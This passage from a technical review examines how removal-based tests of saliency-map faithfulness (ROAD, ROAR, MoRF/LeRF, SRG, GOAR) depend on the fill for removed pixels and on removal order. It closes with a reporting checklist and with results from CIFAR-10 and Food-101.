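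Other researchers choose ROAD mainly to avoid retraining. *Smaller is Better* (2025), which studies models for vehicles, prefers it to ROAR for this reason, and to insertion and deletion because it avoids distribution shift. But ROAD doesn't fully avoid the shift, since the original network was still 22 points less accurate than a retrained one in the MoRF example above. *H-Sets* (2026), which introduces a method for finding groups of pixels that work together, runs only MoRF on the grounds that both orders give the same results. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also describes ROAD as consistent in both orders. However, the correlation between the two orders is 0.58, which is too low to justify leaving one out.

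Recent results show why it is worth running both MoRF and LeRF. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) tested nine methods on satellite images of burned land, and ROAD ranked them identically in both orders. Five of the nine had LeRF scores between 0.620 and 0.629, each with a reported variability of about 0.01, so their exact order means little. The best and worst methods were further apart, and the two rankings clearly agreed on those.

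*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) found the opposite on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, a standard transformer. LeGrad, a method designed for transformers, tied for first of ten methods in MoRF but ranked eighth in LeRF, while Integrated Gradients ranked sixth in MoRF and first in LeRF. Across all ten methods, the correlation between the MoRF and LeRF rankings was about −0.3.

Negative scores explain part of this reversal. LeRF first removes the pixels that Integrated Gradients scores as evidence against the class, and removing them can raise the model's confidence above its level on the intact image. Methods without negative scores can't gain this advantage, and filling the removed pixels from their neighbours doesn't eliminate it.

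Song and colleagues report that ROAD may also share ROAR's bias towards blurry maps. With transformers, an evaluator can sometimes avoid filling the gaps at all. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* removes patches of breast scans by blocking the model's attention to them, so the model computes its answer without them.

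## The view that no fill is neutral and the score must allow for it

Noisy linear imputation is meant to replace removed pixels without the fill itself affecting the network's output. Other researchers doubt that any fill can do this for every image and every model. A fill may leave some of the removed content in place, add something new, or disrupt the context of the remaining pixels. On this view, evaluators should measure how much the fill itself changes the model's output and offset that effect in the score, rather than keep looking for one correct fill.

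### Why a blank is never blank

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave a ResNet-50 images that contained only fill. With most of the fills they tried, the network still confidently predicted a class, because it has no category for images that look empty to a person, such as a plain or noisy rectangle.

They also rated eleven common fills on how much information each removed, measured by the drop in the network's raw class scores, and on how far each moved images from the training images. For the second rating, they measured the distance between the network's internal features for the filled image and those for the nearest training image. The fills that removed more information also moved images further from the training images, and none did well on both measures.

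Painting in a realistic background doesn't solve the problem either. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, so the evaluator removes it, and a generative model paints in new snow because the rest of the picture suggests a winter scene. The classifier's output barely changes, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

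The fill also helps some attribution methods more than others, even in a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If pixel $i$ has value $x_i$ and weight $w_i$, and the fill replaces it with $r_i$, the score drops by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

Suppose pixel A has value 0.9 and weight 1, and pixel B has value 0.2 and weight 3. Setting A to zero lowers the score by 0.9, and setting B to zero lowers it by 0.6, so a good map should rank A first, as Gradient times Input does. Darkening each pixel by 0.1 instead lowers the score by 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B, so a good map should rank B first, as gradient saliency does.

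Picard and colleagues prove that with a fill of zero, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE all get the best possible deletion score on a linear model. When the fill adds random noise to the pixels, they say gradient saliency and SmoothGrad are best. This second result needs a correction, because their noise brightens pixels on average, so the output falls fastest if the evaluator starts with the pixels that have the most negative weights, not the largest. But the best order still depends only on the weights, so they are right that changing the fill changes which method is optimal.

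They propose a separate fill for each network, made by adjusting an image until the features that reach the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. These fills gave a better trade-off than the common ones, and they differed greatly among the nine networks tested.

### Measuring what the fill does

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, set out to measure the effect of a fill. They compared five:

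- Mean: the average colour of the dataset.
- Training image: the matching pixels from a randomly chosen training image.
- Histogram: a single colour drawn from those in the image itself.
- cv2: a classical inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels into the gap.
- Diffusion: new content from a diffusion model, a generative network that turns noise into realistic images step by step.

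The first two ignore the rest of the image, while the other three depend on it.

Their measure is the Reference-Out-of-Model-Scope score, or R-OMS. The evaluator divides the image into segments, fills them one after another in random order, and records the probability of the class that the model predicted for the intact image. R-OMS is the area under that curve, averaged over random orders $\pi$:

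$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathrm{AUC}(\pi)\big]$$

Despite the name, a high score means the filled images stay within the model's scope. If the probability falls slowly, the model can still use the segments that remain. The calculation uses no attribution method, and its result is the same as that of the random control in an ordinary removal test.

The score tracks the probability of the original class because the model's confidence in whichever class it predicts can mislead. If the original class is "dog" and the fill comes from a photograph of a duck, the model may predict "duck" with high confidence. Black squares can likewise lead it to predict "checkerboard" with high confidence. In both cases the probability of "dog" still falls.

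The choice of fill affected R-OMS far more than the other choices did. Blücher and colleagues measured the typical spread that each choice caused:

| Choice | Spread in R-OMS |
|---|---|
| Fill | 0.188 |
| Number of segments | 0.074 |
| Model | 0.055 |
| Shape of segments | 0.037 |

Diffusion scored highest. The training-image fill caused a steep drop because the filled segments did not match the rest of the picture, even though every pixel in them came from a real photograph. The effect of a fill also depended on the model, so a person could not have predicted it by looking at the filled images. Filling segments with the mean colour quickly lowered the confidence of a standard ResNet-50, but a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern procedure, which heavily altered the training images, stayed confident.

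With a vision transformer, they could leave segments out instead of filling them. The resulting curve was close to the diffusion curve, which they take as an argument for the diffusion fill.

However, a high R-OMS may mean either that the fill leaves the context undisturbed or that it puts back what the evaluator took out. A diffusion model that repaints snow behind a husky would score well for the second reason. Blücher and colleagues read a slow fall in the output as a sign that the fill is reliable, whereas Picard and colleagues read a large fall as a sign that it removes information. We can't tell from the output alone which reading is right in a given case.

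### Why each order suits a different fill

Blücher and colleagues then ranked six attribution methods and a random control on 100 ImageNet photographs. They used all 40 combinations of the five fills, four segment counts (from 25 to 5,000) and the two versions of ResNet-50. MoRF produced 17 different rankings and LeRF produced 23. They illustrate the problem with three of the methods:

| Fill and order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
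|---|---|---|---|
| Training image, MoRF | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient saliency |
| Training image, LeRF | LRP | Gradient saliency | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion, MoRF | LRP | Gradient saliency | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion, LeRF | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient saliency |

Sorting the 40 combinations by R-OMS brought similar rankings together. The MoRF rankings agreed fully when R-OMS was high, and the LeRF rankings agreed best when R-OMS was low to medium. R-OMS also predicted how close a MoRF ranking was to the most common one, with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.57 for the type of fill. For LeRF, the correlation with R-OMS was 0.45, below the 0.53 for the number of segments.

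Their explanation is that each order needs room to differ from random removal. With a harsh fill, the output collapses whichever segments go first, so even a perfect map can hardly make it fall faster under MoRF. But a good map can do much better than random under LeRF, by keeping the output up. With a gentle fill, the output stays high under random removal, so LeRF has little room for improvement and MoRF has plenty. The gains over random removal, which they call the most and least relevance gain, make this exact:

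$$\mathrm{MRG} = \text{R-OMS} - \mathrm{MoRF}, \qquad \mathrm{LRG} = \mathrm{LeRF} - \text{R-OMS}$$

Here MoRF and LeRF stand for the areas under the two curves. If R-OMS is 0.2, the first gain can't exceed 0.2, but the second can reach 0.8.

The measured scores fit this account. As R-OMS rose, the attribution methods' MoRF curves moved further apart (correlation 0.88) and their LeRF curves moved closer together (correlation −0.92).

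In the table above, the two tests with the most room, LeRF with the training-image fill and MoRF with diffusion, give the same ranking. But the other two tests, which should be uninformative, also agree with each other. Rong and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are similarly puzzling. Without retraining, the two orders agreed best when MoRF used the harsh mean fill and LeRF used the gentler neighbour fill, the opposite of what this account recommends. A lack of room can explain why a ranking is easily changed, but not why two such rankings would match.

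### The symmetric relevance gain

Since one order is informative where the other is not, Blücher and colleagues add the two gains. R-OMS cancels, and what remains is the area between the two curves, the symmetric relevance gain or SRG:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = \mathrm{MRG} + \mathrm{LRG} = \mathrm{LeRF} - \mathrm{MoRF}$$

For every fill, a random map scores 0 and the theoretical maximum is 1. The idea is not entirely new. Blücher and colleagues note that Samek and colleagues discussed a similar measure in an appendix, and the pytorch-grad-cam package halves the same difference in its version of ROAD.

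The calculation can settle a disagreement. In an invented example, random removal gives an area of 0.20 with the harsh fill and 0.70 with the gentle one.

| Fill | Method | MoRF (lower is better) | LeRF (higher is better) | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Harsh | B | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Gentle | A | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Gentle | B | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

Under MoRF, B wins with the harsh fill and A wins with the gentle one. LeRF reverses both results. SRG ranks A first with either fill, because in each case the removal order with more room for scores to differ also shows the larger difference between A and B, and so determines the sum. Cancelling R-OMS can't explain this, because subtracting the same number from every method's score doesn't change their ranking.

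Across the 40 real combinations, SRG gave 7 different rankings, compared with 17 for MoRF and 23 for LeRF. The SRG rankings differed mostly by swaps between neighbouring methods near the bottom. SRG scores also varied less. For LRP, the variance across combinations was 0.0110 for the MoRF gain, 0.0128 for the LeRF gain and 0.0005 for SRG.

SRG is attractive in practice because it needs less computation. It is meant to give a stable ranking from two orders and a single fill that is quick to compute. The average over ranks that Wickstrøm and colleagues propose also allows for the fill, but it requires a test under every fill. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024) uses SRG with the image's mean colour as the only fill.

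Picard and colleagues dispute that one fill is enough. They computed SRG for 12 attribution methods and 10 fills on a ResNet-50 and found that the ranking still depended on the fill, as much as it did for deletion and insertion. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues saw more stability because none of their fills removed much information. That is doubtful, since the training-image fill made the output collapse quickly. The larger number of methods may also have mattered, because 12 methods have more chances to change places than six. Picard and colleagues don't report how many rankings they found or how strongly the rankings correlated, so the size of the disagreement is unclear.

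They also found that 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the network's training data. This is a problem for the LeRF half of the score, because LeRF is insertion in reverse. Subtracting MoRF from LeRF doesn't remove errors that such images cause in only one of the curves.

SRG does not correct for the effect of the model either. *LibraGrad* (2024) rescales the score so that a random map gets about 50. On this scale, Integrated Gradients scored 64.1 on one vision transformer and 50.2 on another.

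### Moving the image instead of filling gaps

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) avoids gaps altogether. It treats an image with $n$ pixel values as a point in a space with $n$ axes. Setting a pixel to zero moves the point along one axis. Most differences between classes run diagonally across many axes, so the evaluator has to erase many pixels before a retrained model can no longer tell the classes apart.

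The result therefore depends on the choice of axes. If the axes were rotated so that the whole difference between two classes lay along one of them, a single removal would be enough to make a retrained model fail. Removal tests can also miss differences between maps. Suppose two examples from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. One map scores the pixels 1, 2 and 0, and another scores them 2, 1 and 0. The first map matches the real difference better, but both get the same result because a retrained model fails only when both of the first two pixels are removed.

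GOAR treats the map as a direction and moves the whole image:

1. Compute the map for each image and subtract it, scaled to a chosen strength.
2. Add a little random noise, then use a diffusion model to remove the noise and bring the image back towards realistic ones.
3. Train a new model on the altered images.
4. Repeat at greater strengths, and count every image that a retrained model has misclassified at any strength so far.

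The count is cumulative because a strong push can move an image past the point where the classes overlap, and the model can then recognise it again. The diffusion step prevents a form of class information leakage, in which the retrained model learns to identify classes from traces of the subtracted map. When Park and colleagues omitted this step, every attribution method did worse than random.

GOAR was first tested on artificial data with 64 inputs, where the gradient was known to be the correct attribution and noise could be added to it. GOAR gave lower scores to noisier maps, while ROAR, and ROAD with retraining, gave the same result at every noise level. The next experiment used three tabular datasets and simple models whose true feature weights were known. It correlated each test's results with six measures of how well a map matched those weights. GOAR's correlations were positive in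 all 18 cases, from 0.15 to 1.00, and ROAR's were all negative. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, GOAR separated the methods clearly, while ROAR and ROAD placed them close together and below random.

GOAR probably favours gradient saliency, though, much as a zero fill favours Gradient times Input. In a linear model, a push of fixed length lowers the score most if it follows the weights, which are the gradient. The simple models with known weights included logistic regression, for which the gradient is also the correct answer, so tests on them can't reveal this bias. Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad did come out best on the real datasets.

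Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is only to rank them, as it is for many people who use saliency maps. They also warn that the diffusion model may fail to remove smooth, large-scale traces of a map. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* objects that evaluators who use a generative model lose precise control over what changes in the image.

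### Whether the fill should match the explainer's baseline

Cai and colleagues object more broadly that a fill different from a method's own baseline biases the test against that method. This objection applies to the neighbour fill in ROAD as well as to GOAR.

The linear model supports this view. Integrated Gradients gives pixel $i$ the score $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'_i$ is the baseline. With a black baseline, a grey pixel with value 0.5 and weight 4 scores 2, which is correct because blackening it would lower the output by 2. If the evaluator fills the pixel with the same grey, the output doesn't change, and the test counts the correct score as an error.

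The same formula supports the reply, because on a linear model each pixel's Integrated Gradients score equals the drop the test will measure when the baseline matches the fill. No other method can then score higher on the test. Gradient saliency has no baseline, so it can't benefit from such a match. A win under these conditions shows that the method predicts the effect of replacing pixels with one particular fill, which is a narrower claim than faithfulness.

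Blücher and colleagues measured the advantage with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a segment to many random selections of the other segments. Computing these values also requires a fill, so they could combine four fills in the attribution method with the same four in the test.

| Fill in the test | Best fill in the method | Loss in SRG with the worst fill |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 0.044 |
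| Training image | Training image | 0.072 |
| Histogram | Training image, by 0.002 | 0.037 |
| cv2 | cv2 | 0.070 |

The matching fill scored best in three of the four tests and nearly best in the other. Blücher and colleagues find the result reassuring, because with cv2 in the test, Shapley values scored 0.40 even with the worst fill, ahead of LRP at 0.35. But an advantage of 0.07 would be enough to reorder many of the other methods. PredDiff, which removes one segment at a time, scored 0.33 with the matching fill, while gradient saliency scored 0.25 and Integrated Gradients 0.23. Integrated Gradients used a baseline of zero, which didn't match the test's fill, so its narrow loss to gradient saliency is weak evidence of which method is better.

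These results concern methods that fill segments the same way the test does. The effect is less regular for Integrated Gradients on a deep network, which isn't linear, and the matching baseline lost in Hesse and colleagues' test.

No fill value removes the bias, because any value will match some methods and not others. An evaluator can at least run the test twice, once with each method's own baseline as the fill and once with a fill that none of them uses. If a method leads only in the first run, its lead is probably due to the match between its baseline and the fill.

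### What a combined score hides

SRG doesn't show whether a method's score comes from one order or both. In the invented example, method A scored about 0.5 with either fill, but four fifths of that came from LeRF with the harsh fill, and about two thirds came from MoRF with the gentle fill. So two studies that report the same SRG with different fills may have measured mostly different things.

The accuracies that Cai and colleagues report for SwinT contain a real case. With half the pixels gone, the keep test and the removal test behind their combined score gave:

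| Ranking | Most relevant pixels kept (higher is better) | Most relevant pixels removed (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.39 | 45.39 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 42.01 | 24.14 | 17.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 52.03 | 47.98 | 4.05 |

SmoothGrad easily wins on the difference score, although the half of the pixels it ranked highest was less useful to the model than a random half. Integrated Gradients did better than random at choosing pixels to keep but worse than random at choosing pixels to remove. Someone who wanted to keep the most useful half of the pixels would therefore choose the wrong method by relying on the difference score. The score does favor the right method when 30% of the pixels or fewer remain, because SmoothGrad also leads the keep test there.

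The results with half the pixels gone may be uneven partly because the keep test used signed scores and the removal test used absolute values. SmoothGrad may have done worse in the keep test by discarding pixels that had large negative scores but were useful to the model. The combined score also hides this, so evaluators who report SRG should publish the two curves and the random control as well.

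## The view that different evaluations ask different questions

On the SwinT network, SmoothGrad was better at choosing pixels to remove, while Integrated Gradients was better at choosing pixels to keep. Researchers who retrain the model, improve the fill for removed pixels or correct the score mostly treat such conflicts as faults in the tests. Others argue that some of the disagreement should remain because the two orders of removal measure different things.

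### Necessary and sufficient pixels

*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) distinguishes between necessary and sufficient features of a model's input. Removing a necessary feature changes the model's decision, while adding a sufficient feature is enough to produce it. The paper introduces the distinction using air and mammals as examples. Air is necessary for human life but not sufficient, since people also need food. Being a mammal is sufficient for having a spine, but fish have spines too, so it isn't necessary.

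*Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) treats MoRF as a test of necessity and LeRF as a test of sufficiency. A map does well in MoRF if its top pixels are necessary for the prediction, because the output then falls as soon as they are removed. LeRF removes the top pixels last, so a map does well if a few of them are enough for the prediction. *DEX-AR* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for models that produce text about images, interprets deletion and insertion in the same way.

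Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and ignores $x_3$. All three inputs are 1. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is necessary, because removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, but each is sufficient to keep it there. Suppose one map ranks the inputs $x_3, x_2, x_1$ and another ranks them $x_1, x_3, x_2$. MoRF gives both maps the same score, because the output stays at 1 until the last input is removed. LeRF gives the first map a worse score, because keeping only its top input gives an output of 0, compared with 1 for the second map.

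### A reversal without any fill

MoRF and LeRF can also rank two maps in opposite orders. Imagine a model that reads a form with three tick boxes, a, b and c. An unticked box is an ordinary input, so nobody has to choose a fill. The model's outputs are:

| Boxes ticked | a, b, c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a | b | c | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

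Box a has a large effect together with either of the others and none alone. For a form with all three boxes ticked, one map ranks them a, b, c and another ranks them b, a, c:

| Test | Boxes removed | Output for a, b, c | Output for b, a, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF (lower is better) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| MoRF | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| LeRF (higher is better) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| LeRF | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |

Of the six possible orders, the order a, b, c scores best in MoRF and the order b, a, c scores best in LeRF, so no map can come first in both.

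Distribution shift can't explain this reversal if the model was trained on forms with every combination of ticks. Nobody retrained the model, so it can't have learned to infer the class from the mask. Negative evidence can't explain the reversal either, because ticking a box never lowers the output. So even perfect imputation of missing pixels in photographs couldn't guarantee that MoRF and LeRF agree. The symmetric relevance gain would favour a, b, c here, which is the wrong choice for someone who can keep only one box.

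The example shows that a legitimate reversal is possible, but not how common such reversals are. Published rankings usually average over many images, so reversals on single images may cancel out.

### How far the two can differ

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both ideas for sets of features. Let $f_S(x)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest take random reference values. Let $f_\emptyset(x)$ be the average when every feature takes a random value, and let $S^c$ be all the features outside $S$. With absolute differences as the measure of distance, the definitions are

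$$S \text{ is sufficient if } |f(x) - f_S(x)| \le \epsilon, \qquad S \text{ is necessary if } |f_{S^c}(x) - f_\emptyset(x)| \le \epsilon$$

Necessity is a strong condition here, because removing the set must bring the output down to what the model gives with no information. In the tick-box example, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and an unticked box as the reference, a and b together are sufficient because they give 0.9. The only necessary pair is b and c, although removing a lowers the output more than removing any other single box.

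The sufficient pair and the necessary pair both contain b. The paper proves that such sets must overlap if $\epsilon$ is less than half the difference between $f(x)$ and $f_\emptyset(x)$ and if the sufficient set stays sufficient when more features are added. If the sets didn't overlap, removing the necessary one would leave the sufficient one intact. The output would then have to be within $\epsilon$ of both $f(x)$ and $f_\emptyset(x)$, which is impossible because they are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Under these conditions, the distinction between sufficiency and necessity can't explain why two maps mark entirely different pixels.

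The same study looked for both kinds of region in brain scans, using a network that detects bleeding. The sufficient regions covered one or two bleeds but never all of them, while the necessary regions covered at least part of every bleed. Someone who wants to know why the network flagged a scan may need to see only one bleed, but checking whether it responded to all of them requires the necessary region. On 20 scans, many existing attribution methods found sufficient regions, but none reliably found small necessary ones.

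Wang and colleagues compared methods on 9,600 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16. DeepLIFT did relatively well on necessity and Grad-CAM on sufficiency, and no method was best at both. They removed and restored only pixels with positive scores, so negative scores can't explain the difference.

But the fill might explain part of it. Wang and colleagues filled the removed pixels with black, and a compact region from Grad-CAM may be easier to recognise against black than scattered pixels from DeepLIFT. They also averaged over however many pixels each method scored positively, so they compared the methods at different amounts of removal.

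*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) argues that a conflict between MoRF and LeRF is reasonable when high-scoring and low-scoring pixels carry the same information. If a map scatters its high scores across a picture of a ship, the ship stays recognisable whether the evaluator removes the high-scoring pixels or the low-scoring ones. The map then does badly in MoRF and well in LeRF. This explains the conflict but doesn't make it informative about the model, because randomly scattered scores could produce the same result.

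### Choosing a test to fit the use

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, extend the argument beyond removal order. They call two measures of faithfulness rank-non-equivalent if at least one model output has two explanations that the measures rank in opposite orders. They prove that every pair among three common measures is rank-non-equivalent.

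One of the three is infidelity, which treats attribution scores as predictions of how the output will change:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attribution scores, $I$ is a random change to the input $x$, and $s$ is the model's score for the output being explained. The other two measures come from natural language processing. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the top-ranked features are kept, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed.

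The proof uses a model with four on-off features, which scores 20 when all are on. Turning off features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Shanklin and colleagues compare three explanations:

| Attribution scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
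| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation ranks first on each measure. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features alone give a score of only 1 out of 20. As in the tick-box example, turning a feature on never lowers the score.

Shanklin and colleagues then break each measure into three parts, which together they call a faithfulness specification. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the evaluator tries. The assessment says which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation combines the results into one number. They describe eight measures this way, including these four:

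| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | Top patches filled with random values | Drop in score | Mean |
| Insertion | Top pixels restored to a blurred image | Score after restoring | Mean |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted drop | Mean |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Drop in score, paired with the total attribution of the set | Correlation |

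They argue that all eight measures compare what an explanation is taken to mean with the model's behaviour, but that the explanation alone doesn't determine that meaning. High scores for some pixels in a saliency map can mean that the prediction depends on those pixels or that they are enough to produce it. The choice between these meanings has to depend on what the explanation is for, and evaluators should justify their choice of measure by that purpose.

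Wang and colleagues describe a network that recognises stop signs and may have learned to rely on the pole. The network will miss signs that aren't on poles if the pole is necessary for recognition, and may report signs where there are only poles if the pole is sufficient. Wang and colleagues consider missed signs more dangerous, so an engineer looking for this fault should prefer methods that do well on necessity.

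Shanklin and colleagues work through a case from US lending, where a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among the factors that cause it. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a notice with the top two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor.

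If the purpose is to help applicants find errors in their records, this counts against the Shapley ranking. But measuring each factor alone can also fail. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not choose between the two rankings.

Their framework covers only tests that leave the model unchanged. They exclude ROAR because it trains a new model, so the framework has no criterion for when retraining is justified.

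### When disagreement is still a fault

This view could excuse disagreements that come from poor measurement. Deletion with a grey fill and deletion with a black fill are also rank-non-equivalent if they put any two maps in opposite orders. But an evaluator who picked grey because it was a library's default wanted to know the same thing as one who picked black, which is what happens when the pixels are absent. If their rankings differ, at least one of them has a poor measure of it.

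In a linear model, each pixel adds a fixed amount to the output whatever else is present, so MoRF and LeRF always give the same ranking if they use the same fill and run to the end. But Picard and colleagues showed that even in a linear model, changing the fill changes which attribution methods are best, and the difference between necessity and sufficiency can't explain that.

In Rong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, replacing the mean fill with the neighbour fill raised the correlation between MoRF and LeRF on the original network from 0.01 to 0.58. Only the fill changed, so the difference between necessity and sufficiency can't explain all of the original disagreement. Some of the remaining disagreement may be legitimate, but the experiment can't show how much. Rong and colleagues allow that perfect agreement might not be desirable.

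Sometimes the choice of fill is part of the question. In the lending case, an applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues accept that in other settings the choice of reference may be a source of measurement error.

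An experiment with photographs of faces shows how the meaning of "absent" can matter for images. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* found that, for a network that detects smiles, the mouth was sufficient but not necessary. When a generative model repainted the mouth to fit the rest of the face, it drew another smile, so the network's output stayed the same. A grey patch over the mouth might well have changed the output. The repainted image tests whether the rest of the face implies a smile, while the grey patch tests whether the network can detect one with the mouth hidden. An evaluator can choose the fill based on which of these they want to test.

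### What authors should report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the survey that defends ROAR as a test of faithfulness, argues that dependence on a baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state the baseline or present their result as the only correct one. It makes this point about attribution methods, but it applies equally to the fill in a removal test. The survey, from July 2026, proposes a checklist of ten things for authors to report:

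1. The model, how it was trained, and the exact output they are explaining.
2. What counts as a feature, and whether they took absolute values, smoothed the map or otherwise changed the scores before showing them.
3. The baseline or reference distribution.
4. What it means for a feature to be absent, or how they perturbed the input.
5. The path or sampling scheme behind the scores.
6. Which axioms the method satisfies and which it doesn't.
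7. The number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the uncertainty.
8. Whether the map changes when the model's weights or the training labels are randomised.
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.
10. Known weaknesses of the method that may apply.

The survey offers the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Two papers could follow it and still rank different methods first, because the ninth item allows faithfulness to be measured by infidelity, ROAR, insertion or deletion. Elsewhere the survey recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree, but the checklist requires only one.

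The checklist also doesn't explicitly include the test's fill, step size or removal order. One of the survey's worked examples gives an insertion score of 0.74 for an image classifier without specifying the canvas on which the pixels were restored. The example specifies a blurred baseline for Integrated Gradients, but the test may have used a different one. Shanklin and colleagues want authors to report the full specification of the test and their reasons for choosing it.

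## Whether better imputation brings agreement on other data and models

Filling removed pixels from their neighbours raised the correlation between MoRF and LeRF on CIFAR-10 from about zero to about 0.6. That result came from small images, one small network and eight closely related attribution methods. Evidence from other data and networks, including the appendix of the paper that introduced the fill, is less encouraging.

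### Larger photographs

Rong and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same eight attribution methods on the Food-101 photographs, which meant training more than 1,000 networks. The original network was a ResNet-50 that classified 81.67% of the test images correctly. The table shows how well the rankings from different tests correlated.

| Rankings compared | Mean fill | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
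| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.02 | 0.81 |

ROAD doesn't retrain, so the second row matters most to its users, and there the neighbour fill eliminated the little agreement that the mean fill gave. The last two rows are much better for ROAD because, in each order, it ranked the methods nearly as retrained networks did, so an evaluator could still skip the retraining.

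Rong and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to how close together the accuracy curves are on Food-101, especially without retraining. When methods score almost the same, a small difference can change their order. But within each test, the rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.81, and we would expect a weaker correlation if the order were mostly noise. MoRF and LeRF each seem to produce their own fairly stable ranking on this dataset. However, the tests with and without retraining used the same maps and test images, so quirks of those images could have produced similar rankings in both.

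MoRF and LeRF agreed far better when they used different fills. Without retraining, the correlation on Food-101 reached 0.85 when MoRF used the neighbour fill and LeRF used the mean, and 0.46 with the fills swapped. This fits the account of Blücher and colleagues, in which MoRF needs a gentle fill and LeRF a harsh one. On CIFAR-10, however, the opposite combination gave the best agreement, so an evaluator can't pick the right pair of fills in advance.

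### A fill that hides the mask better

Rong and colleagues also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. One fills the gaps, and the other is trained to distinguish filled pixels from original ones, so the training directly targets hiding the mask. On CIFAR-10, the GAN hid the mask better than the neighbour fill did. The small network used to detect filled pixels came closest to the ideal error rate on the GAN's images.

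If visible masks were the main cause of the disagreement between MoRF and LeRF, this fill should have produced the most agreement. These are its correlations:

| Rankings compared, GAN fill | CIFAR-10 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | −0.07 | −0.44 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.90 | 0.54 |

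With retraining, the GAN improved on the mean fill on both datasets, which supports the view that leakage causes some of the disagreement. But on CIFAR-10 its correlation was only about half that of the neighbour fill, even though the neighbour fill hides the mask less well. Leakage also can't explain the correlation of −0.44 on Food-101, because that network was never retrained.

The accuracies don't closely follow the theory either, which is that a better-hidden mask should lower the retrained network's accuracy in MoRF. For Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad and 10% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 74.9% with the mean fill, 69.7% with the neighbour fill and 74.8% with the GAN. The GAN's fill was the hardest to detect and the mean fill was the easiest, yet accuracy was almost the same with both. Perhaps the GAN completed the objects and so made the remaining evidence easier to use.

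Defenders of the leakage account can reply that the GAN had its own problems. In one example from Rong and colleagues, it added new patterns to a dog's body, and they found that it worked poorly when most of an image was missing. With 90% of the pixels removed in LeRF, the original network classified 33.0% of the images correctly with the GAN fill and 56.7% with the neighbour fill. The GAN may also have needed more tuning. Rong and colleagues tried 16 combinations of two settings on CIFAR-10, and the best used the highest value tried for one setting and the lowest for the other, so a better combination may lie outside the range they searched.

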